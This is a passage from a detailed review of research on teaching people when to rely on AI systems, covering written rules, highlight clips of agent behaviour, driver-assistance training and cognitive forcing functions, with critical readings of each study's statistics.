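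The researchers recruited 225 crowd workers and gave each one of three tasks. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers together with behaviour descriptions. Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers made up the AI's answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases from one weak group, and one of five from another. The descriptions appeared only on the ten cases from the weak groups. For example, people shown a description with a short hotel review read that the AI was only 40% accurate on reviews with fewer than 50 words.

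| Task | Weak groups | Accuracy with the AI and descriptions, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones | Fewer than 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher |
| Naming the scene in a satellite image | Golf courses and meadows; glaciers and clouds | No significant difference |
| Naming a bird's species | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher |

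The satellite result arose because the AI could do little to help. People working alone were already right about 90% of the time, while the AI was right on only 22 of the 30 cases (73%). The other two results are weaker evidence for the descriptions than they seem, because the gains come from the AI and the descriptions together. People with descriptions did not score significantly higher overall on any task than people who saw only the AI's answers.

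The best evidence for the descriptions comes from the task of telling red-headed from red-bellied woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse than people working alone. Those who also read that the AI confused the two species 80% of the time did as well as people working alone. As Cabrera and colleagues had hoped, the warning led users to catch errors they would otherwise have accepted.

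Unexpectedly, people with descriptions also seemed to rely on the AI more on ordinary cases, where no description appeared. On ordinary hotel reviews, the AI's answers raised accuracy by about 14 points for people without descriptions and about 21 points for people with them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the AI seems more dependable elsewhere when its errors belong to a few well-defined groups. This effect could help reduce under-reliance, but they don't report the seven-point difference as significant. They had also told everyone that the AI was 90% accurate. People without descriptions saw many more errors than this figure had led them to expect and had no explanation for them, which may have put them off the AI more than an accurate figure would have.

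On the weak groups of hotel reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. A review can only be genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the two weak groups would have got 26 of 30 right (87%). The people with descriptions got about 70%, less than they would have scored by always following the AI. Telling them to "choose the opposite of what the AI says" on the weak groups might have helped them more than an accuracy figure. Users of real systems will seldom need such a rule, since a developer who found this pattern could reverse the AI's answers.

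The descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they wanted to use it again. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have shown the improvement on woodpeckers.

### IntegrAI's lessons

Cabrera and colleagues' participants didn't have to remember anything, because each description appeared when it applied. IntegrAI, the method described earlier for finding regions of cases and putting them into words, teaches its rules before the work begins. After practising the task and reading the human-AI card, the user gets one lesson for each region:

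1. The user decides on a case from the region with the AI's answer in view. They can answer for themselves or press a button to use the AI's answer.
2. The user finds out whether their answer was right and whether the AI's was.
3. The user learns that the case belongs to a larger group and reads the rule for that group, which says whether to rely on the AI there. The screen also shows how accurate the AI and people are on the group, along with a gallery of more cases from it.
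4. After the last lesson, the user repeats every lesson in which they answered wrongly.

One lesson begins with a multiple-choice question about marketing. The rule that follows advises the user to rely on the AI for marketing questions, including those about pricing, branding and advertising. The AI gets 92% of these right and people get 40%, so the user can see why the advice makes sense. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* gives an example of the opposite advice, which is to ignore the AI on pictures of a highway at night.

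In these lessons, unlike in the 2021 tutorial, users don't have to write the rule themselves. They also don't see a contrasting case from just outside the region, so they have to work out from the wording where the rule stops applying.

### Two tests of the lessons

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on the two tasks where they had found regions: spotting traffic lights in blurred road images and answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. They recruited 50 people online for each group. Everyone read the human-AI card, including those who had no lessons. Some people also saw live recommendations, which showed the matching rule beside the AI's answer whenever a case fell in one of the regions.

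| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after IntegrAI's lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, after the lessons and with live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| The same, with live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, after practice with feedback but no rules | 80.4% | Not tested |

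On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%, higher than either the AI or people achieved alone. The gain was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). People who had taken the lessons also used the AI's answer on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% without the lessons, and took about two seconds less per image.

It is less clear that the rules caused this gain, much of which may have come from practice with feedback. One group practiced with feedback on regions found by a different method, DOMINO, and never saw a rule. Its accuracy of 80.4% was not significantly higher than the 77.2% of people without lessons, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity with the task does not explain the whole improvement. But the full lessons beat this group by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points,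 so the difference could easily be due to chance. Several of the traffic-light rules were also too vague to distinguish one road scene from another, as an earlier section showed.

Participants' own accounts of how they decided are mixed evidence that they used the rules. According to GPT-4's summary of their answers, people who had taken the lessons mostly used the AI when they were unsure or couldn't see well, which they could have done without any rules. Some also mentioned the type of road or the presence of cars, which they may have picked up from the lessons.

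The lessons made no difference on exam questions, and Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, which left few cases where people would do better by ignoring it. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and many of these explanations indicated that the question could not be answered as written, for example because it did not specify which president it was about. An explanation like this can warn users without any training.

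The human-AI card may be a third reason. For this task, it listed GPT-3.5's accuracy by subject, including 85% on management and marketing, 44% on moral scenarios and 42% on global facts, so people without lessons had already read much of what the rules were meant to teach. The comparison shows what the lessons added to a good card, which is a harder test than comparing the lessons with no introduction.

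Even perfect learning would have added little. The card shows that GPT-3.5 was right less than half the time on three of the 14 subjects: global facts, machine learning and moral scenarios. If people alone could get 53% of those questions right, which was their average across all subjects, ignoring GPT-3.5 on them would gain about ten points on 3/14 of the questions, or roughly two points overall. Each group's average had a standard error of 1.7 points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of that size.

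On the exam questions, people who received live recommendations without lessons had the lowest accuracy of any group with GPT-3.5's help, 69.8%, and took about six seconds longer per question. Hussein Mozannar told MIT News that people seem to get confused when they receive only recommendations, and that they don't like being told what to do. Accuracy with only recommendations fell on the exam questions but not on traffic lights, and the fall was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.10), though the article says generally that recommendations without training led to worse performance. On traffic lights, people with only recommendations scored 81.4%, about four points more than people without them.

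Combining lessons with recommendations didn't help either. In the traffic light task, people given both lessons and recommendations pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 66.5% of images, and their accuracy of 79.9% was close to the AI's own. They may have come to follow the AI so often that they added little judgement of their own.

### Whether team accuracy hid the learning

Stringham and colleagues argue that the exam study did not show that the lessons had failed. Team accuracy depends on both whether users know the AI's weaknesses and whether they can solve the problem themselves. Someone who knows that GPT-3.5 gets only 43% of machine-learning questions right should still use its answer if they would otherwise have to guess among four options, with a 25% chance of being right. They will then score the same as someone who has learned nothing.

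They therefore tested whether people could predict when the AI would fail. Twenty people recorded, for each of 20 exam questions, whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned IntegrAI's rules for GPT-3.5, with practice and feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again. Five of the questions matched none of the rules, and the right response to those was "uncertain".

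After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants scored higher than before. The average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large compared with how much people's scores varied (Cohen's d = 0.88). People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for those who had it. The improvement was far from even across subjects:

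| Kind of question | Score before | Score after | Rule that people probably applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% | Global statistics and trends |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% | Mathematical questions |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% | Sociology |
| No matching rule | 0% | 63% | None |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% | Mathematical questions |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% | Mathematical questions |
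| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% | Sociology |

The large gains on global facts and elementary mathematics show that people can learn a clearly worded rule in less than 75 minutes, the length of the whole study. Stringham and colleagues are also right that team accuracy can hide such learning. But their study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the teaching from the effect of seeing the same questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues had first tried crowd workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six pilot participants to have understood the task. Ordinary users might learn less from the same material.

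The five questions without a matching rule raise a further doubt about the size of the improvement. Before the teaching, participants had no rules to compare these questions with and no reason to answer "uncertain" for lack of one, so their score of 0% reveals nothing about how well they understood GPT-3.5. If these questions counted towards the overall score, the rise from 0% to 63% on five of the 20 questions would by itself have added

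$$\frac{5}{20} \times 63 \approx 16$$

percentage points. The average gain was somewhere between 11 and 20 points, so most of it may have come from learning when to press "uncertain".

Another problem is that participants recorded whether they *would use* the AI, which is a decision about reliance and not quite a prediction. Someone who expected GPT-3.5 to fail but had no better way to answer might reasonably have said they would use it, and would have lost a point. Asking "Will the AI get this question right?" would have avoided this.

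A drop in score in the table does not always mean the teaching failed. After the lessons, people expected GPT-3.5 to get fewer of the machine-learning questions right, and their score dropped because it apparently answered the handful in the test correctly. But its accuracy on the subject as a whole was only 43%, so their belief about the subject was fairly accurate.

The lessons made people more willing to rely on GPT-3.5 for moral scenarios, where it was weak. Before the teaching, people correctly expected it to fail on 16 of these questions, and afterwards on only three. The lessons advised people to rely on the AI for sociology, and they seem to have applied that advice to moral scenarios too.

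### Wording a rule so that users apply it to the right cases

The sociology rule was accurate and easy to understand. It listed social class, symbolic interactionism, bureaucracy and globalization as examples, but did not name any neighbouring subject that it excluded. People who write rules may tend to leave out what the rule excludes. In an experiment described in *Show or Tell?* (2020), some participants taught others in writing which objects were valuable. Many of the teachers who could see everything mentioned the most valuable objects, pink circles, straight away, but said only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

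A better sociology rule might read: "Use the AI for questions about how societies work, such as class or bureaucracy. Don't use this rule for questions about whether an act is morally wrong, where the AI is right only 44% of the time." Nobody has tested this version, but it addresses the most likely mistake. The extra sentence makes the rule longer, but people in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game did better with one detailed rule than with two separate ones.

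A rule should also describe something users can see before they know the answer. Stringham and colleagues tell the model that writes their descriptions to avoid vague words such as "complex" and "ambiguous" and to name specific characteristics instead. A user can check whether a question involves fractions, but two users may well disagree about whether it is complex. One of IntegrAI's exam rules covered "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which gives users nothing to check.

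Whoever edits the rules should read them as a newcomer would. Two of the traffic-light rules contrasted the region with "the outside examples", a phrase left over from the instructions to the language model, but users had never seen those examples. Mozannar and colleagues now recommend a stricter prompt that limits each description to 20 words and requires it to separate cases inside the region from cases outside. Their sample description for a group of animal pictures is that a picture may contain cows but must contain sheep. This is much more precise than "farm animals" and only a few words longer.

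Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description helps users decide whether to override the AI and what to do instead. Their woodpecker description did this by naming the two species to compare. The hotel-review descriptions gave only an accuracy figure and left people to work out how to act on it. Simplicity and significance are reasons to keep rules short and few, since people who see warnings constantly begin to ignore them.

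In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) judge plain-language summaries of language models partly by whether they are faithful to what the model can do and whether they distinguish it from other models. The second test is also useful for checking rules. "The AI sometimes makes mistakes in difficult mathematics" is true of so many systems that it teaches users little about this one. But a rule that also fits another system may still be worth teaching if users would otherwise misjudge the cases it covers.

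Users also need examples, because careful wording can't settle every doubtful case. *Show or Tell?* concludes that language can convey more precise information than demonstration but relies more on knowledge the teacher and learner share. A sociologist and a layperson may disagree about what counts as sociology. IntegrAI's gallery helps by showing several cases inside the region. It would probably help more if it also included near misses, as the 2021 tutorial did. For example, it could show a question about a moral dilemma with the label "this rule does not apply".

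Many cases will match no rule. Even after practice, participants in Stringham and colleagues' study failed to recognise this on 37% of the questions where no rule applied. A set of rules should therefore end with a default for all other cases, so that users have less reason to apply a rule that doesn't fit. If the AI is more accurate than the user on those cases, the default might be "Otherwise, use the AI's answer unless you have a specific reason to doubt it."

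## Demonstrating how robots, game agents and driver-assistance systems behave

Written rules work best for systems that answer one question at a time. A robot, a game-playing program or a driver-assistance system makes a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. A driver who reads a rule like "the car brakes late when another car merges" still has to guess how late. A ten-second video clip shows how far the gap closes before the car reacts, and what the traffic looked like beforehand.

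Users can't watch everything a system does, and most of it is uneventful. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. A few random clips will therefore probably miss the moments that test the system, just as users who explore freely miss rare failures.

### Choosing the moments that matter

HIGHLIGHTS is an algorithm that chooses clips of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Many such agents estimate a value for each possible action, which is the total future reward they can expect after taking it. Amir and Amir define the importance of a moment $s$ as the gap between the best and worst action values:

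$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ at that moment.

Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man can turn left, go straight or turn right. In an empty part of the maze, the three actions have values of 10, 9 and 9, so the importance is 1 and the choice hardly matters. Near a ghost, the values are 10, 2 and −5, so the importance is 15. If only one clip fits, the algorithm shows the moment near the ghost.

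In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm selected the five most important moments from 50 simulated games. To provide context, each clip contained 40 consecutive game states, ten of them after the chosen moment. A minimum gap between chosen moments prevented the clips from overlapping.

The most important moments may all be alike. Suppose a summary has room for two clips and already contains an escape from a corner (importance 15) and a chance to eat a power pellet (importance 8). The agent then escapes from another corner (importance 12). The basic algorithm would replace the power pellet clip, which is the least important, and the viewer would see two corner escapes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment only with the most similar one in the summary. Since 12 is less than 15, it discards the new escape and keeps the power pellet. The algorithm for choosing teaching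 cases for classifiers avoids repeating a lesson in a similar way.

### Whether highlights help people judge an agent

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for picking the better agent.

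In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips especially misled people who were comparing the best agent with the worst. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, which some participants read as a sign that it would soon lose.

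The second experiment, with 48 people, tested the diversity variant. In the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high with this variant as with the basic version. It made no significant difference to the two easier comparisons. Participants often explained their choice by pointing out that the weaker agent's summary showed a ghost catching it.

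These are good results for choosing between agents, but the experiments didn't test whether people could tell when an agent would fail, which a user who has already chosen one needs to know. People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had chosen correctly. In the second experiment, they made more mistakes with random clips than with HIGHLIGHTS but were about as confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't realise what a short summary has left out.

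### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a similar idea to help people decide whether to use a robot at all and, if they do, when to take over from it. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than taking the best action. With action values, the condition is

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

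where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $t$ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

Subtracting the average instead of the minimum matters when there are many actions. If four actions have values of 10, 10, 10 and −5, the HIGHLIGHTS formula gives an importance of 15, even though three of the four are equally good. Huang and colleagues' formula gives 3.75. Their driving simulator divided steering into 200 possible actions, so there may often be one terrible choice that no sensible driver would consider.

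Huang and colleagues also propose defining a state as critical if the agent nearly always picks from the same few actions there. This definition works only if training has encouraged the agent to act randomly wherever the choice makes little difference. In practice, they found the definition based on action values more reliable.

A user who looks through a robot's critical states may find that it takes the wrong action in one of them, treats a harmless situation as critical, or leaves out a situation that should be critical. For example, a self-driving car's critical states might include pedestrians on a marked crossing but not pedestrians crossing elsewhere. A passenger who notices this will know to be ready to brake for those pedestrians.

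The researchers first tested whether people notice such problems, using the table-tennis video game Pong and 72 crowd workers. One group read only that the program won 95% of its games, and five groups each saw a set of critical states with either no errors or one planted error. A wrong action clearly lowered people's trust. A missing critical state, which is much harder to notice, did not, and people who saw a set with one missing were not significantly more likely to take control when they should have. Almost half of those who saw an error-free set still chose to take over in a situation like one they had just watched the program handle correctly.

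The main study compared two policies for driving on a simulated highway, which had similar crash rates. Policy A crashed once every 700 time steps and policy B once every 640, but B failed in a few simple situations that A could handle. The 60 participants saw either ten critical states for each policy, a one-minute video of each policy, or randomly chosen states. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers sorted the most critical 10% of states into ten clusters and showed one from each.

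People who saw the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001), but the other two groups were not. Seeing the critical states therefore helped people notice a difference that was barely visible in the crash rates. Trust ratings were also higher for A, but not significantly.

People who saw critical states were also less willing to take control overall, even from the worse policy. Huang and colleagues regard this as a gain in trust, but it would be harmful in situations B couldn't handle. Their statistical test pools seven situations, so it can't show whether people took over in the right ones. The method also requires users to know the task well enough to judge which states ought to be critical.

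### Showing what a robot is trying and failing to do

Some failures are hard to interpret even when users see them. If a robot grips a cup and then stops, an observer can't tell whether the cup is too heavy, the battery is flat or the software has crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed motions that show what the robot is trying to do and why it can't. The robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, as if straining to lift it.

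Their method calculates such a motion for each task. It fixes the hand at the point where progress stopped, then looks for a smooth movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base imitate what the hand would have done. For each body part, the method tries to make

$$\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \, (\cos\theta)^k$$

as large as possible, where $v$ is the body part's movement, $u$ is the movement the hand would have made, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Large movements are easier to notice, but a high $k$ puts more weight on the right direction. Suppose the hand should have moved straight up. Leaving out $u$, which is the same for every option, an elbow movement of 30 cm at 60° from vertical scores 15 if $k$ is 1, and a movement of 10 cm straight up scores 10. With $k$ at 3, the value used in the user studies, the sideways movement scores only 3.75 and the upward one wins.

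In two preliminary studies, each with 60 people, participants preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and they found the goal and the obstacle clearer when the robot repeated the attempt three times. In the main study, 120 people watched a simulated robot fail at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new motions, designed using these findings, and half saw the robot simply repeat the failed action. With the new motions, 95% ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60% for simple repetition. The correct cause had an average rank of 2.0 out of five with the new motions, compared with 3.0 for simple repetition, so many people were still unsure why the robot had failed.

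Participants also rated the robot with the new motions as more trustworthy, although it was no more capable than the other. This may be reasonable, since a robot that makes its failures obvious is easier to supervise. But Kwon and colleagues did not test whether people who had seen the motions could predict what else the robot could not do. The method works only for tasks in which something stops the hand from moving further, and only if the robot detects the problem, so it would not alert people when a robot picks up the wrong cup without detecting the mistake.

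### How a highlight reel can mislead

Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouts use to judge players, which often show only successful moves. Such a reel is useless for calibrating trust, because a robot that drops one glass in 100 and one that drops 30 can both supply five clips of perfect handling. HIGHLIGHTS does not select for success, and its creators intend it to show failures too.

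Even an honest selection of clips will often show no failures. If a system mishandles 10% of its important moments, five clips chosen without regard to outcome have a 59% chance of containing no failure. If they contain one, the viewer sees a failure rate of at least 20%, double the true rate. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries convey how likely each situation is. For example, a caption could read, "The car meets a merging lorry about once an hour and brakes too late one time in ten."

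Another bias comes from using the agent's own estimates to decide what is important. Suppose an agent has never learned that black ice is dangerous. It will assign similar values to braking and to driving on, so the moment will have low importance and the summary will leave it out. Viewers are therefore least likely to see the agent's worst blind spots. Amir and Amir suggest combining the estimates of several agents, which would help unless all the agents share the blind spot. Developers could also add moments that the agent did not choose, such as accidents, near misses and human takeovers. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also argues for looking beyond the moments with the largest differences in value, and notes that earlier user studies had focused mainly on how proficient people thought an agent was.

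Summaries of several agents can also mislead when they describe each agent separately. Suppose two delivery robots share two corridors. On 40% of runs, robot A goes left and robot B goes right, on another 40% they do the reverse, and on the remaining 20% both go left. Each robot goes left on 60% of runs, so a summary of each robot's usual route would show both in the left corridor, which happens on only 20% of runs. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) identifies this problem in a simpler kind of summary that it compares with its own method. The 20 participants in its study rated the new summaries slightly more complete but not significantly better in other respects.

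### Written summaries of behaviour

Viewers of clips have to work out the agent's pattern of behaviour themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) tried having a language model do this. They recorded 50 runs of an agent in a simple grid world, converted everything the agent observed and did into text, and had GPT-4 Turbo summarize its behaviour. According to one summary, an agent with a short field of view followed the wall on its right until it met an obstacle.

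Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the written summary was better than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to choose which of three short videos showed the agent that matched a summary, the written summaries gave no significant advantage on any of the three questions.

The written summaries may also persuade people too easily. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked them and supported about 82% of the points, counting partial agreement as half. Every student who assessed the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls" rejected it. Some participants liked the summaries because they explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had seen only the agent's observations and actions, so any reasons it gave were guesses. Admoni and colleagues suggest illustrating each written pattern with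 clips, which would let viewers check the claim.

Clips are most useful for systems that move. Amir and Amir doubt that clips would suit a virtual personal assistant. Software agents built on language models generally need other material.

### Training drivers

The public needs this kind of teaching most for driver-assistance systems. At Level 2 of the standard scale of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the driver can stop supervising but must take over when the car signals them to. A driver who mistakes a Level 2 system for Level 3 might stop supervising it, which could be fatal.

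*User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching people to use a car that offers both levels. Everyone read a general description. One group also read a four-page owner's manual, and another answered seven multiple-choice questions with feedback on each answer. They then switched between modes in a simulator, where an experimenter rated them from 1 (no problem) to 5 (needed help).

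| Change of mode | Description only | Owner's manual | Interactive tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving to Level 3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Manual driving to Level 2 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Neither method was better overall. The manual was better at teaching that Level 3 is unavailable on some roads, and the tutorial did well on a restriction that one of its questions covered. Each group had only eight people, all BMW employees, so the study can't support finer distinctions. A real manual can run to 500 pages, so the four-page version probably overstates how well manuals work. The study measured how well people operated the controls and understood when they could switch the system on, not whether they could tell when it was about to make a mistake.

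Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023), in *Is text-based user manual enough?*, tested how drivers take over from driving automation. They gave 30 people with little or no experience of it a written guide, a video or an interactive guide with practice. The written-guide group knew less about strategy than the other two, and the interactive guide improved people's driving when they had to take over.

Practice is not always more effective than other kinds of training. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) taught 36 middle-aged and older drivers about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance. One group read extracts from owners' manuals, another studied a short illustrated lesson on a tablet, and a third practised in a simulator. The simulator covered eight situations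 in which the systems may fail, such as cruise control not detecting a stationary car, or lane-keeping following the painted lines into a lane closed off by traffic cones.

The tablet lesson produced the largest gains in understanding the systems' limits. On real roads, drivers who had taken it also switched on both systems about 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manuals. Zhang and colleagues describe this as safer use, but the number of activations doesn't measure whether drivers chose suitable moments. Chen and colleagues' result suggests practice may matter more for reacting to a failure than for knowing about it.

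The tablet lesson also comes closest of these to testing training that stresses a system's limitations. Zhang and colleagues thought manuals might not emphasise limitations enough, so they designed the lesson to show where the systems fail and when to take over. Learning about these failures evidently did not put drivers off. But the lesson was also clearer and better illustrated than the manuals, so its emphasis on limitations may not explain the difference.

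Earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite give more reason to stress a system's limits. In a 2024 study by Singer and others, training that emphasised what a system could do made people overconfident, even though the information was accurate. A highlight reel of successes has the same problem. A 2015 study by Beggiato and others found that drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered on the road. Simulated failures or repeated lessons might help drivers remember them.

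Drivers also have to be willing to use the training. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, held focus groups with owners of partially automated cars, who said they had learned mostly by trial and error and did not want a demonstration from dealership staff. The researchers then lent people a Ford Mustang Mach-E for a 107-mile drive and left training materials in the car without telling drivers to use them. Everyone had a flip-book. Half could also watch a video while parked, and half could play short interactive lessons at set points on the route.

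More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and people were significantly more likely to report using the lessons than the video or the flip-book. Greatbatch and colleagues did not test whether the lessons improved anyone's driving. They also chose a quiet route and timed the lessons for straight stretches without merging traffic, which would be much harder to arrange for ordinary journeys.

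## Support while the user is working

Some tools appear while the user is deciding whether to accept, check or reject a particular output. Unlike lessons given in advance, these tools don't require users to remember what they learned or notice that it applies. But they take time whenever they appear, including in the many cases where the system is right.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) groups methods of calibrating trust by whether they give people information, make them think, or build their skills in advance. Live support mostly gives information or makes people think, and some forms take much more effort from the user than others.

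| Form of help | What the user has to do | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure beside the answer | Read a number and decide how much weight to give it | A few seconds |
| Answer only on request | Decide whether to ask | One click |
| Own answer first | Solve the case alone, then compare | About as long as working without the system |
| Enforced wait | Study the case until the answer appears | Whatever the designer chooses |
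| Prompt when trust seems wrong | Read a warning and reconsider | Only on cases that trigger it |
| Verification button | Click and read the evidence | Depends on the evidence |

### Making users think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think about the case. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to catch their own mistakes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on people working with a simulated AI.

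The study's 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. The AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing something else. Workers could catch this mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

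The two ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately with a short explanation, and one also showed the AI's confidence score when it was low. The three forcing designs delayed the suggestion. One hid it until the worker asked for it, another required workers to answer alone before they saw it and could revise, and the third first displayed "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds. The results below are for choosing the ingredient to remove.

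| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but workers still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the results give no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button that takes one click. For the complete answer, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

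Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the steps also led people to reject some right suggestions. With the AI wrong on 25% of the meals, accuracy on the other 75% must have been about

$$\frac{0.56 - 0.25 \times 0.08}{0.75} = 0.72 \quad \text{without a forcing step and} \quad \frac{0.57 - 0.25 \times 0.27}{0.75} = 0.67 \quad \text{with one.}$$

Forcing steps led to about 19 more correct answers for every 100 wrong AI suggestions, and about 5 fewer for every 100 right ones. At those rates, the steps raise accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. These are rough estimates from published averages, and the loss of 5 correct answers may be partly due to chance.

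Buçinca and colleagues also compared workers by their need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps raised the share of correct complete answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers, but only from 3% to 6% among low scorers, which was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing steps could widen the gap between the two groups. But the groups gained about equally at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers.

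Surprisingly, the people who disliked the forcing steps were those who enjoy thinking. With the steps, they trusted the AI less (3.56 compared with 3.89 on a 5-point scale) and were less keen to use it often. The other group's ratings did not differ significantly between designs. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people generally preferred to avoid mental effort. That preference may explain why forcing steps are generally unpopular, but it doesn't explain why people who enjoy thinking disliked them.

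Forcing steps have also failed elsewhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three of them did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in a study with 373 participants. Perhaps they failed because nobody can check whether a patient will become violent the way a worker can check a list of ingredients against a photograph.

The kind of checking users do matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the five contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly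 fewer faulty drafts than people who imagined a different step, but participants found imagining a different step more helpful.

People who did either exercise did not accept significantly more or fewer faulty drafts than people who did neither. An adjusted analysis links the search for assumptions to less accurate feedback than in the control group. But that analysis also reverses the raw results on which tasks were hardest, so it may report effects in the wrong direction. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in mental workload between the groups, so the exercises did not seem to tire people.

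### A button for checking the answer

A verification button lets users form their first reaction to an answer without interference and then test it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment on such a button by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

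Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was mandatory for some and optional for others. The remaining participants had no way to verify the answer. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who saw only the icon or left the button unused. When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it.

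So about half of potential users don't click an optional button, probably including many who need it most. Those who do click may already be more sceptical, which would make the button look more effective than it is. Making everyone click avoids this problem, but McVerry gives no separate figures for the people who had to click. Because every answer was false, lower trust was always an improvement, so the experiment can't show whether people who verify a true answer go on to trust it as they should.

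### Confidence figures

Many systems can compute how likely each answer is to be right, and reading this figure takes the user very little time. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether people make good use of it.

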